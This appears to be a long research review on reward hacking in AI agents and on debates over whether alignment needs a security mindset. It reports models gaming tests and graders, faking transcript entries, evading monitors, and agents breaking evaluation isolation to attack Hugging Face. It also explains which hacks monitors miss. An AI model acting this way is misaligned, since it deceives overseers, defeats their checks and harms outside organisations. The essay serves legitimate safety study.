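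A model that hacks often on one benchmark may rarely do so on another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the five models on two other benchmarks, and the models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted folders and least often on ImpossibleBench. Comparing a 2025 rate from one benchmark with a 2026 rate from another therefore cannot establish whether reward hacking has become more common.

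Agents sometimes look for exploits even when there are none. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs of each. The agents had no network connection and could not change any files, and Gui had removed later versions of the software, which might have contained the answers. Eight of the nine models still searched for a leaked answer, in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, did only one thing that resembled such a search, and it was a normal step in fixing the problem in that task.

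Gui attributes this habit to training environments that did leak the answers. This fits an observation by METR, whose agents often tried to read solutions that they wrongly assumed were stored on the machine. Gui did not test the explanation, which would require access to the models' training. If it is right, the assumption that an agent will not look for answers can fail even in a deployment where looking gains it nothing, because training already rewarded the habit.

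### Capability, training and task difficulty

Newer models are more capable than older ones, and most have also had more reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. Either change could increase hacking. Separating their effects requires two models that differ in only one of these ways, and developers rarely release such pairs.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model further to produce the second, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers tested both models in up to eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a file describing a task was empty, and a crude grader would accept an invented answer. In another, an assistant short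 of its sales quota could reach it by recording invalid sales.

The second model exploited the settings more often than the first in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over the pairs, the exploit rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. If training pressure were the cause, we would expect a larger rise in the coding settings, because much of the models' training had involved code.

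Reinforcement learning had also made the second models more capable. Some of the first models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat, so part of the rise may reflect ability and not a stronger tendency to exploit. The comparison also does not show whether the models learned specific exploits during training or a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits in new settings. Gao and colleagues' curves do not settle this either, since they show what happens when optimization against one flawed grader continues, and these pairs were tested against graders not used in their training.

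Varying how long a model reasons before it answers is the cleanest available test of capability because it keeps training fixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models, and every model exploited the settings more often overall at high effort. The effect was weak. Error bars overlapped for three of the six models, and each model exploited at least one setting less often when it reasoned more. Two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. These results suggest that additional ability at the time of use matters less than training.

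Comparisons between models also suggest that capability alone does not explain cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, yet Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which gave agents very long software projects, GPT-5.5 submitted work that clearly attempted to bypass the grader in 26.0% of 200 runs, compared with 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, though all three were near the frontier of capability. Developers do not publish enough about their training to show which differences in training produced the gap.

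Evidence conflicts on whether models hack more on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found that they do, as did Gui, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on repairs that had been easier in their original form. Selection favours exploits on hard tasks because honest solutions are rare there, but no task in their benchmark, ImpossibleBench, has an honest solution, so difficulty can affect only the exploit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand the code even to cheat, and complicated code takes longer to understand.

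The studies also define difficulty differently. Roth and colleagues used the average time that models took to solve a task honestly, but a longer run gives an agent more chances to open the planted folder. Run length probably doesn't fully explain their result, since half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run. Gui used the variation in a model's scores over repeated attempts, which is highest for tasks that models solve some of the time and low for tasks they never solve. None of the three studies made a task harder while keeping everything else about it the same. METR's comparison of HCAST with RE-Bench is even less controlled, because on RE-Bench the agents could also see the whole scoring function and used different supporting software.

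### Two failures of isolation

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. One assumption of the evaluation was that agents working on separate tasks were isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

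The agents were trying to get a passing score. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness cannot be exploited. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the answers the grader expected, but believed it would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check.

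"Every task has a solution" is a neutral assumption, since no optimizer gained anything from the design error that made it false. But its failure put pressure on other assumptions. An agent with an impossible task can score only by exploiting the grader, and in this case its attempt to do so led to the breach of isolation. A developer who had checked only the network would have missed that the impossible task was one of the causes.

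AI agents have also sometimes violated the assumption that a transcript accurately records what an agent did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), investigators found at least some faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all the fakes they saw were small. The agents' main target was the grader, and Greenblatt reports in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Faked transcripts would still mislead people who rely on them.

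The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares also depend on how many agents ran on each model, so they do not measure how inclined each model is to behave this way. OpenAI has said that agents had communicated without permission in training since May, but the investigation did not cover those episodes, so the investigators could not establish whether training had rewarded such cooperation.

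The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. The assumption that failed was that the test environment had no internet connection. It was false because of an unnoticed misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environment. The models did nothing to create the connection.

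The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text, and their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate at which models misuse an open connection can't be calculated because Anthropic did not publish how many of the runs had one.

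The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model, the most recent of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. This is consistent with newer models behaving better, but each model faced a different situation, and Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

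In OpenAI's case the agents broke the isolation themselves, while in Anthropic's case they happened to find a gap that people had left. The formula for fixed facts covers Anthropic's case. An agent's skill did not affect the chance that somebody would misconfigure the network, but it did affect the chance that the misconfiguration would lead to harm. An agent that could not break into anything could have had the same connection for months without consequences.

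### Hardware faults

Most published figures on hardware faults in large training runs come from developers' accounts of single runs. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributes 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Most were obvious failures that stopped the run. Six were cases of silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error message, or roughly one per 150,000 GPU-days.

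Google's engineers wrote in their 2023 report on the first Gemini models that they expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. To find the faulty chips, they repeated computations exactly and compared the results, and they scanned idle machines for defects.

If faults strike chips independently, the expected number grows in proportion to the number of chips and the length of the run. At Meta's rate, a run ten times as large would have about 60 silent corruptions in the same 54 days. The rate per chip should not depend on how capable the model is, because nothing in ordinary training searches for a defect that raises the score. The definition of a neutral assumption predicts this, but the two reports only give counts, without comparing fault rates between weaker and stronger models. The counts also exclude any corruption that nobody noticed.

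The contrast between reward hacking and hardware faults is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is largely indirect. Repeated measurements show that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation. The evidence on hardware faults consists of counts from two runs and a physical reason to expect faults to scale with the hardware. That reason does not apply to deliberate memory attacks like those of Lin and colleagues.

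### Falling rates and the mitigations behind them

Reward hacking is declining, according to some developers' figures. Anthropic tests its models on coding tasks that have no honest solution and publishes the results in the system card that accompanies each new model. The figures below come from two secondary accounts of those cards, *Reward Hacking* for Claude Mythos Preview and AllThings.How for Claude Opus 4.7. Both give the same figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

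| Model | Hacked by default | Hacked when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The default rate barely changed, and the improvement is mostly in how well the models follow an instruction not to hack. The sample may also be small, since 40 is the smallest number of trials that could produce all of these percentages exactly, although any multiple of 40 could too. With 40 trials, the difference in default rates between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would be 18 hacks against 15, which could easily be chance. The drop from 37.5% to 12.5% would be 15 hacks against 5, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

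Independent tests of Claude models give mixed support for a decline. Rates were very low in *SWE-Marathon* and in Gui's study, but Claude Opus 5 opened the planted files in 30.7% of Roth and colleagues' runs when it had no instructions about them.

Instructions not to cheat can work well on some tasks and barely at all on others. On the ImpossibleBench puzzles with contradictory checks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under loosely worded prompts. A strict prompt, which told them to stop and report any flawed test, reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the repair tasks with contradictory checks, a similar change of prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat on one of its tasks made almost no difference. In 14 of 20 runs, o3 planned a hack even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real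 consequences.

In Roth and colleagues' table, specific instructions usually work better than general ones, but developers can write them only for exploits they already know about. Roth and colleagues therefore treat the general warning as the realistic case. With that warning, every model still opened the files in more than a tenth of its runs.

Another mitigation is to give agents an acceptable way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split, with large reductions in models from OpenAI and xAI and little or no benefit in the rest. This option removes some of the pressure that an impossible task creates. Many of the agents in the ExploitGym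 evaluation faced impossible tasks, but nobody has tested whether the option would have stopped them.

Restricting what an agent can access has more reliable effects. Hiding the tests brought cheating on ImpossibleBench close to zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance and stopped them from editing test files, the main way Claude models cheated. It did not stop them from writing code that recognised particular tests. In *SWE-Marathon*, layered defences caught all 132 bypasses that the researchers identified, so none earned a reward. The agents kept trying, however, and the researchers could identify only attempts that left a trace.

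Developers also change the training itself by repairing graders as exploits appear, giving judging models more detailed criteria, and adding instructions to training prompts to limit what a model learns from hacks that earn a reward. Limiting this learning matters because rewarded hacking can lead to other harmful behavior. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite studies in which models that had learned to hack became more likely to sabotage code and oversight, including *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Anthropic researchers.

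METR prefers fixing the grader to penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, because penalties discourage the hacks that the monitor detects and favour the ones it misses. In 2025 METR wrote that the disappearance of blatant reward hacking would call for closer checks. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's methods could also detect worse behaviour. If a later model visibly cheated much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection.

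Monitors can miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to pick out the cheating transcripts from ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on coding puzzles but only 42–65% on software repairs. Some of the cheats they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions. If a training process penalised only the cheats these monitors detected on tasks like the repairs, at least a third would go unpunished, and the monitors' count of cheats would omit them.

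## Does training an AI create an adversary?

An agent that rewrites its tests or breaks out of its sandbox acts much like an attacker, but researchers disagree about whether alignment methods have to withstand an opponent, as locks and ciphers do. Some of the disagreement arises because "training" can mean both the algorithm that adjusts a network and the system it produces. The algorithm only strengthens whatever scored well, but the system may acquire its own aims.

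### Why gradient descent does not fight back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that computer security is a poor model for alignment. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope estimated the risk at about 5%.

Pope argues that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers learn what gets through and do more of it. An alignment technique that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time would be as likely to succeed on the second use as on the first, he argues, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. He considers such a technique close to a full solution, partly because developers could train several systems and have them check one another. If three systems each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least two did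 would be about 0.03%. However, systems that share a flawed grader would not be independent.

Pope accepts that chatbots face adversaries in the form of users who look for prompts that make a chatbot break its rules, but he observed that ChatGPT itself did not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. He also doubts that good values require resistance to every input. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that nobody has good values. Pope cares more about whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid the situations that would corrupt them. If they do, their own search won't be directed at situations that violate the assumption that they will behave well.

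Pope concedes that a serious enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself. But he argues that an AI nobody has built yet cannot make present research adversarial. He wants methods that never create a hostile intelligence, and acknowledges that Yudkowsky wants the same but thinks it is much harder.

Pope adds that security researchers can usually tell whether they have broken something, while alignment researchers often cannot. For example, John Wentworth described self-reinforcing patterns that might take over a search and divert it from its objective. Another researcher built an artificial 16-dimensional example in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. About two and a half years later, a third researcher raised the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that such patterns become rarer as dimensions increase. People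 still disagreed about what this implied for real networks.

Pope's 99% is more reassuring if he is counting training runs than if he is counting attempts within a run. If 99 in every 100 training runs produce a system with good values, the next run has a 99% chance of doing so too. But if 99% of the attempts within a run are honest, and the other 1% fool the grader and outscore them, the best of 64 attempts cheats 47% of the time, even though nothing has adapted to the technique. Choosing between finished systems has the same effect. If 1% of runs produce a system that cheats, and cheating earns the best benchmark results, a team that ships the best of 20 systems will ship one that cheats 18% of the time.

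One critic objected that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system thinks back. The critic added that an AI system is intelligent by design, and that a technique might work only because the system isn't yet thinking about it. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, and that only a misaligned product of training would. He sees the real research problem as building an AI that doesn't game its specifications, and he thinks large pretrained models have brought enormous progress on it. He cited a language model that at first learned shortcuts from a small set of examples, but with more pretraining learned the general linguistic rule. The critic agreed that training is neutral but described it as a search for a program that does well on a chosen score and dataset, and believes most choices of score and data would produce a misaligned system.

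### Agents that pursue a grader's verdict

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that the need for an unexploitable grader comes from a particular design. Developers build an *actor* that proposes plans and a grader that scores them, and try to make the actor want high scores. If the developers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Some plans would fool the grader into giving enormous estimates, and an actor that wants high estimates will look for those plans. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that withstands an actor of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

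He illustrates the design with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. Then the boy who pursues ratings realises that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. When he becomes far more intelligent, he finds a string of meaningless symbols that would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a string, because writing it isn't hard work.

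Turner notes that the difficulty hardly depends on the goal. A superintelligent actor could exploit a grader for petting dogs or moving a strawberry as easily as a grader for human values. From this he concludes that the problem is asking an agent to maximize evaluations, and that a different design might avoid it. He thinks making the grader smarter along with the actor does not help. Checking a plan is normally easier than devising one, but not when the planner knows how the checker works and is trying to fool it.

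He objects to agents whose main aim is a high rating, not to using a grader during training or to agents that compare a few plans and pick the one that seems best. His argument therefore applies to the trained system's own search, not to the training algorithm's. The algorithm is still under pressure to violate the assumption that the policy will not exploit the grader, even if the trained system does not aim for high scores.

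Several readers doubted that a capable system could do without the kind of search Turner rejects. One wrote that refusing to build systems that look for high-scoring plans would work only if planning were unhelpful or everyone agreed to forgo it, and that otherwise someone would have to find a way to get the benefits of planning safely. Agents might also learn to plan internally anyway, the reader added. Another thought that human brains choose plans roughly this way and that an artificial general intelligence would have to as well. Turner strongly disagreed, saying that he usually considers at most three plans and relies mostly on his habits of thought and his sense of what to think about next.

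Wei Dai, another participant, argued that an AI that picks the highest-rated of all possible plans should win a fair contest against one that does not. Turner replied that such a search wastes effort, because the agent must also defend its judgment against every misleading plan the search turns up. Dai then pointed out that people fall into cults and destructive ideologies even though each person considers few ideas, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does and would then meet dangerous ideas as often. Turner granted that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had thought, but held that an agent with sound aims would try to avoid them, while an agent seeking high ratings would search for them.

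A simple calculation supports part of each position. Suppose an agent compares equally good plans, and its estimate of each is off by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The plan that looks best out of three is overrated by 0.85 points on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2 points. An honest agent that considers few plans makes small mistakes, as Turner says, and its mistakes grow as it considers more, as Dai feared. The rating-seeking agent does worse because it also tries to produce the errors.

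In 2022, Turner claimed that trained systems would not primarily pursue reward. Reward hacking had spread by 2025, and people asked him whether he had been wrong. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025) distinguishes two behaviours that are both called reward hacking. One is gaming the specification, which means completing the task in an unintended way, such as writing the expected answers into the program. The other is optimizing reward, which means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. In one Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude by small steps towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary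 reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

His readers were less sure that the two behaviours can be separated. One said OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intend, since for o3 this can include tampering with the tests. That reader saw no evidence of pure reward optimizers, but expected the trend, if it continued, to make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons. Another mentioned an AI that was supposed to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. A third considered the timer an input, like a camera, rather than part of the reward function itself.

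A system that only games specifications will exploit the gaps it finds while finishing a task. A system that wants reward would put more assumptions under pressure, because it would have a motive to attack anything that influences the reward, including parts of the training setup that no earlier cheat had touched. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a shift in this direction, from models that stumbled on hacks to models that reason about how they will be evaluated. But Turner points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't establish what it wants. "To get higher reward" could be loose language for doing well, a phrase it learned from text about AI, or a step towards some other goal.

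### Extreme search without hostility

MIRI's researchers start their argument from search, though they are often taken to predict a hostile machine. Yudkowsky set out much of the argument on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* acknowledges that an AI system is not an adversary if everything goes right. The similarity to security comes from maximization. Anyone who expects maximizing a criterion to produce a certain result implicitly claims that every other possible result scores lower.

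Arbital's central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal from its creators. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI's formula selects whatever actions yield the most reward.

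Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar oversight when he suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and art. Those would earn more reward than doing nothing, but the AI would earn far more by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

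A security designer has to find a design that survives every attack an opponent can think of, while a bridge designer only has to find one that stands up. The article gives the example of a program that guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password. Its builder puts the computer in a fortress and proves that the program only ever answers yes or no. But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. If the password consists of lowercase letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, but an attacker who times the answers can find it letter by letter with at most 520 different guesses, repeating each many times to measure the delay. The builder's proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer.

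Even experts can't expect to anticipate everything a much more intelligent opponent might notice. Arbital therefore advises against entering such a contest at all. The first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to cause harm or disable its safeguards.

A commenter thought the article conflated two problems. In one, developers optimize a system for some measure and regret it when the measure goes up. In the other, they optimize for that measure but get a system that pursues something else. The commenter found it sensible to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well, but much more speculative to assume that gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it does something impressive. A defender pointed to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who have no explicit drive to spread their genes, many of whom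 use contraception.

Pope rejects that comparison, arguing that evolution could not have made early humans care directly about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas human values appear throughout a language model's training data. He also notes that evolution shaped only the genome, which influences how a brain learns, while developers adjust the whole network. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) similarly called the case for deceptive alignment flimsy. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training because it has other aims it means to pursue later.

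The milder problem has become much less controversial since then. In the MIRI report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) traces reward hacking to the use of proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and unit tests for working code. By this explanation, a system that isn't hostile can still hack its reward if training reinforces high scores on a measure that falls short of what people want.

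### The Omni Test

Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, or Omni Test, turns the advice not to play into a check on designs. Developers imagine that their system knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If it would then do harm, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure that it will never have such power. Arbital compares the bug to rocket software that crashes when four planets line up. Engineers would fix the software without asking when the next alignment is due, because the crash shows that the program mishandles some more general case.

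Most safety arguments contain guesses about what a system cannot find out or do. The Omni Test is meant to keep such guesses from becoming "load-bearing premises". For example, if programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button, they are assuming that no gain will happen faster than they can react. A design that passes the test would have the AI detect any new, unapproved ability and pause itself. Similarly, a system limited to approved kinds of plans stays safe when new options appear, while one that avoids a list of forbidden plans may not.

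The test assumes that two of the three conditions for a loaded assumption, reach and search, are met, and checks only the third, gain. A design passes if causing harm would not get the system anything it wants. The test therefore catches assumptions that hold only because the system is still too weak to break them, such as the assumption that it will stay confined to a computer it would like to leave.

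Physical barriers are still useful as a second line of defence. Developers might put the hardware in a cage that blocks radio signals, in case a system designed not to seek outside contact does so anyway. They should first design the AI to be safe without any barriers, and then build barriers that could contain it if that design fails.

The underlying rule is Arbital's non-adversarial principle, under which developers should never construct a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. A search for ways to harm them wastes computing power even if it finds none. Turner used the same principle to argue against his actor and grader system, since one half would be trying to trick the other. He and MIRI therefore agree about which designs to avoid, although he is more hopeful about the alternatives.

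One commenter asked whether the Omni Test should apply to each part of a system separately, so that the system would have to stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this was very ambitious, and doubted that large differences in power would go unnoticed in normal operation. The reply was that a good design would detect when one part had got too far ahead and either limit that part or shut down. The question matters for current safeguards, because using a weaker model to monitor a stronger one depends on the gap in ability between them staying small. No developer can make a system omnipotent to run the Omni Test as an experiment, so a claim that a design passes has to rest on an argument about the system's goals.

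### Random failures that create an opponent

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, took a middle position in an online exchange about MIRI's use of the security analogy. He agreed that developers who face a powerful adversarial optimizer need security, but said they should avoid building one. They could do that by making sure their systems are trying to do what people want, keeping the systems weak, or not building them. He found it odd to accept a powerful adversary and then work out how to contain it, and would try that approach last.

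Shah also explained how an adversary might arise without any prior adversarial pressure. Suppose developers use a detector to catch signs that a system is starting to work against them. At that stage nothing is trying to fool the detector, so it misses a problem only by chance. But a missed problem can turn into a capable opponent that resists correction, so developers need a detector that very rarely misses, even by chance.

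How low the failure rate must be depends on how often a failure could occur. If there are 100 occasions on which an opponent could emerge, and a technique fails independently on 1% of them, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, the technique can fail on no more than about one occasion in 10,000. This requirement is much stricter than Pope's 99%, although neither figure involves an adversary. The calculation holds only if training never rewards the system for getting past the detector. METR fears that training would do so if developers penalized the reward hacks that a monitor caught.

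Another participant defended MIRI by quoting Nate Soares, one of its leaders, who said the danger does not depend on AI systems acting adversarially. A program might have a dozen flaws, none serious in normal use, that an attacker can chain together in a way the programmer never considered. A powerful search can do the same without malice, because the highest scores often lie in strange and extreme conditions.

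Shah expected capable AI systems to avoid such extremes. He argued that developers would abandon an AI that ruthlessly pursued a simple goal long before it reached human level, because it would keep breaking common-sense rules. Useful systems would have to learn those rules and would probably be uncertain about their goals. Most extreme states are good for only a few goals, so an uncertain system has reason to avoid them. He also thought that systems would easily learn certain limits, such as that people do not want to die. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 do not fit this view well, since they were highly capable and went to extremes for a test score, though they did no damage on the scale that MIRI fears.

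Shah's optimism depended on AI improving gradually. He hoped that failures short of catastrophe would show developers what they had overlooked, and said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky's defender answered that a safety approach should also work if developers accidentally end up with far more optimization than they intended. Shah agreed that such an approach would be better, other things being equal, but expected it to take a lot more time and effort.

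### Learning as a source of pressure

In a February 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, the author tried to explain the pressure without appealing to hostility or to what he or she considered vague talk of strange selection forces. The author also found the picture of a planner and a grader unsatisfactory, because modern networks do not work that way. In the author's view, the systems that call for a security mindset all learn. For example, a database's owner may assume that nobody can read it without a password. If the software has an easily discoverable flaw, some users will eventually find it, and the assumption will fail.

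A better learner is more likely to act on its developers' mistakes. The author expects developers of superintelligent systems to make many, because they would be training systems in fields where nobody can judge the work. Suppose developers train a superhuman programmer, rewarding it for good performance and penalizing it for every security flaw they find. At some point it writes a program with a flaw they cannot detect. They give it the highest reward, which reinforces writing undetectable flaws, although they did not intend this and the system did not plan any deception.

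A commenter pointed out that this holds for some assumptions but not others. The assumption "this AI cannot escape its box" depends on whether the AI finds a way out. But a false assumption in a nuclear reactor or an aircraft control system can cause an accident even though the system understands nothing. An intelligent system might also realise that an assumption will fail and do nothing about it, or tell its developers. The author replied that the important assumptions are about the learning system itself, such as that a model trained only to predict the next piece of text will not learn to make long-term plans.

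The commenter's last point identifies a missing condition. Discovering that an assumption is false lets a system exploit it, but the system will tend to do so only if that raises some score. In the case of the programmer, the developers create this incentive by rewarding work whose flaws they cannot see. If they also rewarded the system for reporting flaws, a more capable system could help them correct their false assumptions, provided that they could tell true reports from false ones.

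### Where the views part

Pope, Turner, Shah and the MIRI researchers differ most about how easily developers could build a hostile system by accident. Pope thinks that networks trained on human writing start out close to human values, so ordinary training will usually produce acceptable systems. His critics think that few combinations of score and data will produce an aligned system. Measurements of reward hacking do not settle this. They show that models learn to exploit gaps in graders, which Pope's argument about gradient descent does not rule out, but a system that cheats on its tests may still have tolerable aims elsewhere. Evidence that models generalize from rewarded cheating to sabotage counts more directly against Pope.

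Turner and his readers disagree about whether powerful planning requires a search wide enough to mislead the planner's own judgment. His case would be stronger if developers could make agents better at long tasks without making them more likely to look for weaknesses in their evaluators. If both kept increasing together despite efforts to separate them, his readers' doubts would look better founded.

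Shah's view also requires that early failures be visible. A commenter on *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting* argued that large-scale reinforcement learning on long tasks makes every alignment problem harder, because it rewards consequences and developers struggle to set the right constraints. The commenter listed reward hacking among the problems that had surprised developers, and warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Developers could then see fewer early failures even as the systems got worse.

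The writers also set different standards for success. Pope would accept a technique that works 99% of the time, because developers can use it repeatedly and compare the results. Shah wants a much lower failure rate, since a single missed case could produce an opponent. MIRI wants developers to fix any design that would foreseeably cause harm if the system became powerful enough, however unlikely that seems.

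## Should adversarially loaded assumptions count for more?

Whatever safety standard developers adopt, they usually have to choose between methods that all have weak points. Suppose Plan X depends on three neutral assumptions, such as that the chips compute correctly, and each fails 2% of the time. Plan Y depends on one loaded assumption, that the policy will not exploit the grader, which fails 1% of the time with today's models. Plan X fails if any of its assumptions fails. If they fail independently, that probability is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, so Plan Y looks almost six times as safe.

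Now suppose each new generation of models multiplies Plan Y's odds of failure by ten. Those odds are 1 to 99 today. They rise to 10 to 99 after one generation, a probability of 9.2%, and to 100 to 99 after two, or about 50%. Plan X's odds of failure are about 1 to 16, 6.2 times Plan Y's odds today, so X becomes the safer plan once Y's odds have grown by more than that factor.

The tenfold growth is invented, and the choice between the plans depends on it. In the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, further training raised the rate of exploits by 32% to 170%. If each generation raised Y's failure rate by 170%, X would become the safer plan after two generations, but at 32% it would take seven. A change of task could matter more than a change of model. METR found that o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on one set of tasks as on another, and a jump that large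 would reverse the ranking without a new model.

### The argument for extra weight

The case for giving loaded assumptions extra weight has five steps:

1. A loaded assumption fails more often as the optimizer improves.
2. Developers' evidence about the assumption comes from weaker optimizers than the one they will use.
3. Its past success therefore overstates its reliability.
4. A good score can hide its failures, and the failures tend to occur together.
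5. Counting it like a neutral assumption therefore understates the risk.

### Better optimizers and honest work

A better model also solves more tasks honestly, which leaves it less to gain by cheating. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 0.1% of attempts and exploits the tests in another 0.1%, so half of the passing attempts are exploits. A stronger model might solve the same task honestly 20% of the time and exploit the tests 0.5% of the time. Exploits would be five times as common but make up only 2.4% of passing attempts, so training on this task would reinforce mostly honest work.

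Premise 1 is therefore safest where the work gets harder as the models improve. This is common, because developers want new models for tasks that old ones could not do. But the premise is still a claim about how people use models as well as about the models themselves.

Some loaded assumptions also have a limit on how likely they are to fail. The chance that a policy exploits the tests is at most the chance that the tests have a gap. If developers are right to put that at 5%, Plan Y stays safer than Plan X through any number of generations. Multiplying the odds by ten each generation leaves out this limit. But few developers could justify that much confidence in a large collection of tests. The models that searched 1,860 benchmark tasks found exploits for 22% of them. If each task independently had a 22% chance of having a gap, a set of 20 tasks would include at least one with a gap 99% of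 the time.

### Records that weaker attackers made

One objection to Premise 2 is that developers can test the model they are about to release, so their evidence need not come from a weaker one. This is a good reason to prefer fresh tests to old ones, but a test usually involves fewer attempts and shorter tasks than real use. If 10,000 test runs produce no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, which would allow 3,000 exploits over ten million uses. The same arithmetic applies to rare hardware faults, but unlike a fault, an exploit becomes more common when it works, because the attacker will reuse the prompt and share it.

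Neutral risks also grow with scale. Engineers can predict the growth in hardware faults from the number of chips, but nobody has a comparable rule for how many more exploits a better model will find.

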